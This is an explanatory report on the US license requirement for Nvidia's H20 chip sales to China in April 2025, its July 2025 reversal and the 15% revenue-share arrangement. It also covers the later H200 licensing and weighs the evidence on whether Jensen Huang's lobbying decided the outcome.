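# The H20 license requirement of April 2025 and its reversal in July 2025

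## What did the United States restrict in April 2025, and what did it cost Nvidia?

The H20 is an artificial-intelligence chip that Nvidia, the dominant American maker of such chips, designed for sale in China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it could no longer ship the H20 there without an export license, which the Commerce Department grants for a given destination or customer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion and lost billions more in sales. In July 2025 the company announced that the government had assured it of licenses. Some accounts credit the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, others to a bargain with China over rare-earth magnets, and others to a strategy of keeping Chinese developers on American chips.

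### A chip built to fit the limits

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in autumn 2022. The first restrictions covered the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips, according to the company's quarterly report for the three months to 27 April 2025. They applied only to chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A second round of restrictions in October 2023 blocked these sales. By then the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 policy paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

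The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a test and relied mainly on computing power. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 296 × 8, or 2,368. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, 148 trillion, so the score is the same. Controls on data-center chips start at 2,400, so the H20 scores just over one percent below the threshold. The H100, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, scores roughly 15,800.

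A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with at least 3.2 points of computing power per square millimetre. The H20 has only 2.9 because it keeps the H100's large die, about 814 square millimetres, so the lower threshold doesn't apply to it either. By these figures, the H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar gap, "over six times", for the H200, a later chip with the H100's computing power and better memory.

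With a seventh of the H100's score, the H20 is a poor choice for training a large model from scratch. Inference, which means running a trained model, depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. A language model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. Much of the time, the arithmetic units are idle until the data arrives. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35.

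That ratio is close to the one used by the Institute for Progress, which says the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute took its figure from an analysis that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, when the chip was new. The figure does not apply to every kind of inference. Reading a long prompt, for example, requires a lot of arithmetic, and the H100 is much faster at that. The H20 also has links of up to 900 gigabytes a second to neighbouring chips, which allow many chips to work together on one large model. The 2023 rule no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to slow the links as it had on the H800.

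### The argument for restricting it

Officials were mostly worried about training when they wrote the 2023 thresholds. That focus looked dated by early 2025, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of working before they answer, which multiplies the inference each question takes. Developers had also begun to use inference to make models, by generating synthetic training data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the good ones. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued in March 2025 that the controls should follow this shift. Nvidia did not dispute the technical premise, and on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, Huang told analysts that reasoning takes about a thousand times as many tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes) as a one-shot chatbot.

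The Institute for Progress made the fullest case against selling H20s to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of them, or about 1.33 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. The Institute estimated that these orders would more than double the stock already in China. It argued that no Chinese maker could fill the gap, because Huawei's 910C reached perhaps 60% of the H100's inference performance and Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs. Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it could get made, so the Institute reasoned that each H20 took manufacturing capacity from a better chip for an American buyer.

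The Institute also argued that the shipments were probably illegal already. A separate US rule forbids the export of even modest chips to China if they will go into a "supercomputer", which the regulations define as a system with 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power (or 100 of double-precision) within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The Institute put each H20 at 74 trillion operations a second, so about 2,700 of them would reach the threshold. It estimated that the 338 servers needed would fill 85 cabinets and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles, which is well within the volume in the definition. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to split their order among at least 494 separate clusters.

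The 74 trillion figure is generous because it refers to a shortened number format that Nvidia offers for AI work. In full 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches 44 trillion, which raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips. The conclusion still holds, because a buyer of hundreds of thousands of AI chips would not want them split into groups of 4,500. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, held 200,000 chips at the time.

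The Institute's evidence of a past breach is weaker. Tencent's public code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The Institute calculates that if Tencent did the main training on fewer than 2,700 H20s, it would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so the Institute infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster. That is a reasonable guess about how a company facing competition behaves, but Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and a slow run is possible.

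The Institute's first recommendation was that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires a named company to get a license, without a new public rule. For the longer term, the Institute wanted the export-control thresholds to include memory bandwidth.

### The notices of 9 and 14 April

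On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery at a data center in, say, Malaysia. The published version of *The H20 Problem* can hardly have prompted the requirement, since its notes cite web pages consulted on 15 April.

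A second notice followed on 14 April, and Nvidia disclosed both in a securities filing the next day. The government said on the 14th that the requirement would stay in place indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters dispatch on the filing. Nvidia said the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. The Institute for Progress went further in a note added to its paper, writing that the government had found that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. Nvidia described only a risk and did not mention a violation.

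Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit a gap in the existing export controls, and the order closed that gap. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, regardless of computing power. Fortune (2025) reported on 16 April that the controls also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s* noted reports from earlier that week that the administration was dropping the plan after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, so investors had reason to be surprised. The United States and China were also raising tariffs on each other that month. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 7.6%. The next day, shares in the memory maker SK Hynix fell 3.9% in Asia.

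A license requirement is formally weaker than a ban because the Commerce Department can approve exports. Reuters reported that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licenses, and Nvidia prepared its accounts on the assumption that it would not.

### The write-down

Nvidia warned in the April filing of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. A company takes this kind of charge, called a write-down, when it no longer expects to recover the cost of its inventory and purchase commitments. The word "indefinitely" probably mattered because chips keep most of their value if the company may ship them in three months, but not if they have no foreseeable buyer.

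Nvidia's final charge was $4.5 billion. According to the notes to its quarterly report, about $1.9 billion of this was for H20 inventory it already held, and $2.6 billion was for goods it had not yet received. Nvidia has no factories of its own, so it has to commit to purchases from manufacturers and component suppliers well in advance, and it had matched those purchases to its Chinese customers' orders. When it lost the customers' orders, it still had obligations to its suppliers and recorded a liability for them.

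Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, complained on the May earnings call that the license requirement gave the company no grace period to sell its inventory, although the H20 had been on sale for more than a year with the previous administration's approval. She also said the chip had no market outside China.

That last claim puzzled people because Nvidia's chips were so scarce. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia’s chips are among the world’s hottest commodities*, asked supply-chain specialists and an analyst about it. Arash Azadegan of Rutgers Business School thought the H20 would need "a lot of expensive tweaking" to suit other buyers. Matthew Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush said buyers who had a choice would pick a better chip. A deep discount might have attracted some buyers, but Bryson thought it could also have reduced sales of Nvidia's better chips. Several of the specialists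 expected the stock to be scrapped.

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia sold some H20 inventory outside China in the following quarter and recorded a $180 million benefit from it. That sum is small compared with the $4.5 billion charge, which suggests that Kress had been only slightly too pessimistic.

Nvidia had estimated a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion because the company found it could re-use certain materials. Neither Kress nor the quarterly report specified which materials.

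Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of exactly $4,538 million in its results of 28 May. The company included it in that quarter's cost of goods sold, which reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs. Adjusted gross margin was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge. Even so, Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69% from a year earlier, and its net profit was $18.8 billion.

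### The lost sales

The charge measures what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend, not the sales it lost. Press coverage at the time often confused the two.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between the start of the quarter in late January and the notice of 9 April, but could not ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended on 27 April. For the next quarter, to late July, it forecast that the controls would cost it about $8.0 billion in H20 revenue, which Kress described as the orders it had planned for. Nvidia still expected total revenue of about $45 billion because sales of its newer Blackwell chips were growing fast.

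Huang had given a larger figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), recorded in Taiwan in May. He said that Nvidia had "walked away from $15 billion of sales" and estimated the lost tax revenue at perhaps $3 billion. Analysts' estimates of the lost sales had ranged from $10 billion to $16 billion, according to heise online's *Jensen Huang*. The $2.5 billion and the $8.0 billion total $10.5 billion, so about $4.5 billion of Huang's figure would have to fall in later quarters (it matches the write-down only by coincidence). When a Bank of America analyst asked about this remainder on the earnings call, Kress confirmed that Nvidia had further orders it would be unable to fill, but gave no figure. The $15 billion is therefore best read as a round number for the whole order book, much of it sales that Nvidia had yet to make.

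Adding the write-down to the lost sales would count the write-down twice. If the goods Nvidia wrote off had cost $4.5 billion and would have sold for $12 billion, Nvidia would have made $7.5 billion on them with a license and lost $4.5 billion without one. The difference is $12 billion, the same as the lost revenue, so the lost revenue already includes the write-down.

Huang cared more about a third figure, the $50 billion a year at which he valued the Chinese market for AI chips. That estimate covers potential sales by all suppliers, and Kress told analysts that the market would grow to nearly that size in the future, so it should not be counted in the cost of the April order. The size of the market does explain Nvidia's alarm, because the company had no replacement for the H20 to offer there. It had already cut the computing power of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100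 and the H20, to comply with the 2023 limit. To meet the new terms, it would also have had to cut the bandwidth that Chinese customers were paying for. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," Huang told investors on 28 May.

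## How was the requirement reversed, and did the sales resume?

Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025. On Monday 14 July, when Huang was in Beijing for a supply-chain exhibition, Nvidia announced in a blog post that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again. It wrote that the US government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted" and that the company hoped to start deliveries soon. The post also mentioned the meeting with Trump, but dated it only to "this month" and did not connect it with the licenses. Officials confirmed the change on 15 July and gave several reasons, including rare-earth magnets and the wish to keep Chinese developers on American chips.

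### What changed in July

The license requirement stayed in force, although Fortune (2025) wrote on 1 August that the ban "was lifted" and much of the press used similar words. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, quoted Huang telling reporters in Beijing that the government "has approved for us filing licenses to start shipping H20s". Taken literally, that is permission to apply, which Nvidia had had all along. But the government had now promised to grant the licenses, so Nvidia, which had assumed in April that it would be refused, expected approval.

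The government's assurance that it would grant licenses did not itself allow Nvidia to ship H20s. The government could still decide which customers got the chips, how many and when, and it could ask for something in return, as it did in August.

### The first licenses

Fortune reported on 1 August that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. Members of Congress from both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said the Commerce Department had been right to ban the chip. A group of Democratic senators, including minority leader Chuck Schumer, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a late July letter that chips like the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not.

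Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the fiscal quarter that ended on 27 July. Huang went back to the White House in early August, and press reports citing unnamed officials said that the government issued the first licenses within days of the visit. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, states that the government granted licenses in August for "certain H20 products" and "certain China-based customers". Fortune had dated the first licenses to July, but the annual report is more reliable because Nvidia received the licenses. On either date, the wait lasted weeks.

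### The 15% revenue share

On Monday 11 August, Trump told a White House news conference that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, NPR). Trump said that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions, that he had wanted 20% in exchange, and that Huang had negotiated the share down to 15%. The White House confirmed that AMD would pay the same share on its own restricted chips (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia to 'follow the rules'*). Nvidia responded that it follows the rules the government sets, which most readers took as consent.

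On the earnings call of 27 August, Kress told analysts that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was by then presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Nvidia warned investors in a filing that any request for a percentage of revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors without such an arrangement.

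Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, set out two legal objections under oath on 2 December 2026, in a closed interview with two House committees. He said that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the license system, does not allow the government to charge a fee for considering an export license, and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government might answer the first objection by saying that it wanted a share of later sales and was not charging for the paperwork. But that would make the second harder to answer, because a charge that rises with the value of goods sold abroad looks a good deal like an export tax.

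The constitutional argument may not cover every H20 sale. The clause protects goods exported "from any State", but the manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If an H20 went straight from there to China, the government could argue that it had never left an American state. No court has had to decide the question in Nvidia's case because, by Teter's account, the company never paid.

Gooding (2026) reported in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, recalled telling the administration that Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Teter said "we didn't pay any 15 percent" on the H20s that Nvidia did ship, "which wasn't very much". The two committees released the 183-page transcript on 7 December, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview*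 (2026).

Teter has an obvious interest in showing that Nvidia stayed within the law. But his testimony fits what Kress told investors fifteen months earlier, down to the word "expectation", and a false statement about a payment to the Treasury would be easy to expose. The testimony also corrects later accounts. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that the administration reversed course after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to share 15% of revenue. The assurance of licenses came in July, about four weeks before Trump announced the share, and Nvidia's top lawyer denies that the company ever paid it. This does not rule out an earlier private discussion of a payment, but none of the public statements from July mentions one.

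### Beijing's response

The Chinese government was less eager for the chips than Washington had assumed. At the end of July, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). They were concerned that someone outside China might be able to locate the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that its chips contained such a back door.

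The summons was public, but the pressure on buyers is harder to document. Press reports in August 2025, citing unnamed people, described Chinese officials urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Beijing did not publish an order against the chip. Kress gave these reports some support on Nvidia's November earnings call, saying that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blaming "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

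Politics and competition are difficult to separate as causes. If officials tell a company to buy Chinese chips, a Chinese supplier wins the order, and Nvidia can attribute the loss to either one. A lack of need for computing power is unlikely to explain the loss, because Chinese companies had reportedly placed very large orders for the H20 before the April notice, and the chip had not changed since.

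### How many H20s Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, the first full quarter with licenses, according to VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls. Nvidia's annual report gives about $60 million in revenue under the August licenses for the whole fiscal year. The last quarter therefore added roughly $10 million, though both figures are rounded.

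The $60 million in licensed sales amounts to about 5,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each, the price the Institute for Progress used. Chinese orders outstanding in the spring were for about 1.33 million chips. Before the April notice, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in a little over ten weeks, or about $63 million a day, so the licensed sales equaled roughly one day of earlier sales. If Nvidia had paid the 15%, the government would have received about $9 million.

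Nvidia had already left H20 sales to China out of its August forecast, even though it had licenses for a few customers by then. The reversal restored very little of the business that the April requirement had ended. US licensing explains some of the shortfall, since the August licenses covered only some products and buyers, but in November Kress attributed it to a lack of orders.

### The H200

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

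The government's share of the proceeds also went up. Huang testified in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50%, that he himself proposed 15%, and that they settled on 25%. Teter remembered Trump "casting around" among rates from 5% to 25% and said Huang's part was to explain how each would affect the business. By his own account, however, Huang also bargained over the rate.

This time the government collects the money through an import tariff. The H200 license requires an inspection in the United States before the chips go to the customer, so Nvidia has to import them from Taiwan first, and they incur a 25% tariff on arrival. At least on its face, a tariff on imports is neither a license fee nor a tax on exports, so it avoids both of Teter's objections to the H20 arrangement.

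The Commerce Department published the terms in a January 2026 rule, which replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licenses with case-by-case review. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), applicants have to show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, and that the exports will not reduce the supply for American customers. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China may receive at most half as many of the chips as Nvidia sells in the United States.

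The Chinese government reacted to the H200 much as it had to the H20. In the same week, officials told companies not to buy H200s unless they had to. One unnamed source described the instructions to Reuters as "basically a ban for now".

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for China out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters dispatch. Nearly 580,000 of these were Nvidia H200s. The other 300,000 or so were AMD chips, which matches the total of the AMD entries listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips.

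The records, dated 11 May 2026, mark these transactions as "Approved, not shipped", but some critics described the chips as already shipped. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. That proportion is correct for approved chips (272,000 of 879,000), but the records do not show that any of those chips had been shipped.

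Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China began late. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters found that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, none of which had received chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, testified on 14 July that shipments had started but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August China was admitting H200s case by case and its companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

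Sales then rose sharply for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, Kress told analysts on 17 November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). That was forty times the H20 revenue under the 2025 licenses. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised around $600 million for the government.

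Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department has published a count of the H200s delivered. The $2.4 billion in revenue that quarter could account for at most 200,000 chips, because an H200 surely costs more than the H20's $12,000. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That would put the number in mainland China in the tens of thousands, perhaps a tenth of what the United States had approved.

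Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports. That number fits poorly with the revenue, so Nvidia had probably not booked most of those chips as sales, or else the estimate is too high. On the November call, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, but did not explain why.

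## Did Huang's lobbying bring about the reversal?

Several facts support the view that Huang's lobbying brought about the reversal. He spent the spring and early summer of 2025 asking officials to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. He met Trump in the Oval Office on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that licenses would be granted. Trump told reporters in August that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, wrote that Nvidia had gone from the "chief target" of US technology controls to their "chief influencer".

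The case for Huang's influence conflates several claims that need different evidence. Officials could have listened to Huang without being persuaded. They could have used his argument to defend a decision they made for other reasons. Or he could have changed the outcome, which is what most people mean when they credit him with the reversal.

### The dinner at Mar-a-Lago

Huang had access to Trump before the H20 license requirement existed. The two men met at the White House on 31 January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, while officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls to get Nvidia's chips. On 4 April, Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

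Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR on 9 April that the White House had put its plan to restrict the H20 on hold after the Mar-a-Lago dinner (*Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). Officials had worked on the plan for months and were ready to carry it out that week. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had jointly called for such controls in February.

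Two unnamed sources told NPR about the hold, but only one said that it followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in AI data centers in the United States. NPR could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third person said the rules were progressing slowly because the Bureau of Industry and Security was short of staff after federal cuts and had lost its most senior export-control expert.

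According to Nvidia, the government notified it of the license requirement on 9 April, the day NPR published its story. Both accounts can be true. The hold may have lasted a few days, and NPR's sources may not have heard that it was over. Or one part of the government may have gone ahead while another still thought the plan was frozen. A third possibility is that nobody ever decided to spare the H20, and people who noticed a delay connected it with the dinner. In any of these cases, the dinner gained Nvidia five days at most. Nvidia declined to comment to NPR and disclosed the notice only on 15 April, so for almost a week the public account was that Huang's lobbying had worked.

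Neither the dinner nor the investment promise prevented the license requirement. On 14 April, Nvidia announced American investments that Goldman (2025), in *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy*, put at $500 billion. They included more than a million square feet of space to build and test chips in Arizona and supercomputers in Texas. The government told Nvidia the same day that the license requirement would last indefinitely, so if there was a bargain, the White House did not keep its side. Goldman treated Nvidia's announcement as the promise that NPR's source had described, which is plausible, although the source had spoken of data centers and Nvidia announced factories.

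Huang's access to Trump, including a dinner, was not enough to prevent the H20 license requirement in April, even with a very large investment attached. A longer lobbying campaign could still have brought about the reversal in July.

### The campaign from May to July

In early May, Huang discussed the progress of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a closed session. In mid-May he joined Trump's Gulf tour, during which the administration agreed in outline to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. The deal rested on the premise that the United States gains when other countries build their AI on American hardware, which Huang wanted officials to apply more widely. It set no direct precedent for China, however, because the Emirates are an American partner.

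David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor turned White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the Gulf sales on that ground and became Huang's most useful ally. The New York Times' *US has lifted restrictions on AI chip sales to China, says Nvidia* describes Sacks as one of several administration members who gradually came to share Huang's view. It is hard to say how much of this was Huang's doing, since Sacks had spent a career investing in technology companies and may have needed little persuading.

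Huang defended the H20 on commercial and strategic grounds. He said that China was home to half of the world's AI developers and that Nvidia needed to keep them. He argued that if Nvidia left, Huawei would take its customers, use the revenue to grow and then compete with Nvidia in other countries. In a podcast recorded in Washington in the week of the Oval Office meeting, he said that the American "tech stack" should be the global standard, as the dollar is for money. He also stressed that the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

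At his confirmation hearing in January, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that Nvidia and other companies "need to stop helping" China. He was still hostile in June, when he told a House subcommittee that Chinese companies were trying to copy American technology, but by 15 July he was defending the H20 sales on television. Huang may have influenced him, since Quartz wrote that Huang had reportedly made his case directly to Lutnick as well as to Trump. But Lutnick changed his position within days of Trump, so he was probably just following the president.

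### The meeting of 10 July

The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) reports that neither Nvidia nor the White House would say what Huang and Trump had discussed, and predicts that the public will very likely never know exactly how Huang got his way. Within days, Tripp Mickle published a partial account in The New York Times. OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* reproduces its opening. Huang repeated his case for American chips as the world's standard and told Trump that leaving the Chinese market to local rivals was a serious error. Sacks sat nearby and supported him. Mickle wrote that by the end of the nearly hour-long meeting, Trump had said that Nvidia's chips could return to China.

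Mickle's account of Huang's Oval Office meeting with Trump is the best evidence that lobbying decided the matter. It relies on two unnamed people "familiar with the meeting", who may or may not have been in the room. Mickle cites them for what Huang said to Trump. The sentence about Trump's agreement has no separate attribution, so it presumably comes from them too. Anyone who knew what happened in the meeting probably worked for Nvidia or the White House, or had heard it from someone who did. People close to Huang or Sacks would have had reason to present the meeting as the turning point.

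Counting each later article as separate evidence would overstate the support for Huang's influence. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that insiders credited his influence for the change, while the administration tied it to a deal over rare-earth magnets. But its account of the lobbying campaign draws on The New York Times and CNBC, so it is not independent confirmation.

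Even if Mickle's sources were accurate, they described when Trump told Huang of the decision, and he may have made it earlier. Trump could have already agreed to release the H20 for the sake of trade talks, then listened to Huang's case for an hour before telling him. To determine whether Huang persuaded him, one would need to know what Trump intended on the morning of 10 July, which no public account covers.

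Trump's remarks make it believable that he was persuaded. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July, with Huang in the audience, he said that he had once wanted to break Nvidia up, "before I learned the facts here". Aides had told him that competitors would struggle to catch up with the company. He was talking about competition policy, and he credited his aides, not Huang. Still, by his account he had dropped a strong view about Nvidia after a briefing, and he seemed quite happy to say so.

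### Huang's denial

"I don't think I changed his mind," Huang told reporters in Beijing on 16 July. He said Washington and Beijing had settled the matter in whatever trade talks they were holding, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025).

Huang had good reasons to play down his influence whether or not his lobbying had worked. Members of Congress were already suspicious of it, and Trump would have disliked reading that a chief executive had persuaded him. Huang was also repeating the administration's position, since officials had linked the licenses to the trade talks only a day earlier. His denial and the anonymous claims that his lobbying worked are about equally weak evidence.

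His denial was also narrower than the headline suggests, because he accepted that he had made an argument and denied only that it had settled the matter. He told the same reporters that Nvidia could "influence" governments and "inform them", and described his role as explaining the unintended consequences of their policies.

### What Huang said under oath

Huang gave sworn testimony on 1 December 2026 to the leaders of two House committees, which released a 253-page transcript three days later. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He said he had spoken with Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone, and had met Lutnick about as often. He rarely exchanged text messages with Trump and never emailed him.

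These numbers are lower than one would expect from Huang's earlier remarks. Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* quoted him as saying on a podcast in December 2025 that he was in regular contact with administration officials, and he began a sentence about them with "Every single time I called". The statements don't strictly conflict, because he could have called many officials often and the president seldom. His testimony also covers the time before October 2026 and refers to "a year", which may not include the spring of 2025.

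Huang's contacts with the government were only part of Nvidia's. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Teter, the general counsel, spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. If that is right, Nvidia was in frequent contact with Lutnick's department, which grants its export licenses, even if Huang rarely called the president.

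Huang testified that he routinely removes messages and had changed the settings for some of them. He said he did not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. When Trump phoned, Huang usually went somewhere he could talk alone. Investigators may therefore find little evidence at Nvidia of what was said on the calls. They may learn more about the 10 July meeting, because Huang said other Nvidia employees were generally present when he met Trump or Lutnick in person. Any employee who attended could say what Trump agreed to and whether he seemed to have decided beforehand.

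The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, criticized Huang's interview in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), citing "serious concerns about his inability to recall basic facts". Cameron reported that the White House Counsel's Office had emailed guidance to Huang's lawyers before he testified. The office confirmed that Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege, which would have let him keep his conversations with Huang confidential, but urged Huang to be "thoughtful" about what he disclosed. Huang's lawyer told the committees that the office had not instructed him to withhold anything.

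Lutnick may be able to fill some of the gaps. He is due to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December 2026, and the committee has authorized its chairman to subpoena him if he does not appear. Senators could ask him when he learned that the H20 licenses would go ahead, and from whom. Separately, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees are investigating the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

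### The $10.5 million and the ballroom

CBS News also reported that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group where he was a longtime board member. Much of that money was spent after the July reversal, so the full sum could not have contributed to it.

Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, a rewrite of the CBS story, puts the 2025 figures at $1.8 million for the association and nearly $5 million for Nvidia. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives more exact figures of $1.82 million and $4.97 million. These add up to $6.79 million, leaving about $3.7 million of the CBS total unexplained. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace that remainder either.

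CBS may have included spending from part of 2026. In the first quarter of that year, Nvidia spent $1.29 million and the association spent $450,000, or $1.74 million together. Two quarters at that rate would bring the total to about $10.3 million. This is only a guess, but if it is right, about a third of the money was spent in 2026.

Most of Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending also came too late to affect the H20 decision. The company spent more than $1.7 million in the first half of the year, compared with about $350,000 a year in earlier years, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Nearly $1 million of that came in the first quarter, before the restriction, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Nvidia therefore seems to have spent less in the second quarter, when the campaign for the H20 was at its height, than in the first. Its spending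 then rose to $1.9 million in the third quarter, which had barely begun when Trump and Huang met.

Nvidia spent the later money for other purposes. CBS described an effort to influence federal lawmakers, but Congress did not vote on the H20. Trump and the Commerce Department could restrict the chip and release it without legislation. Nvidia spent $1.44 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Quiver Quantitative found that its filing for that quarter lists the Chip Security Act, the annual defense bill and the export regulations themselves. By then, Nvidia already had its H20 licenses.

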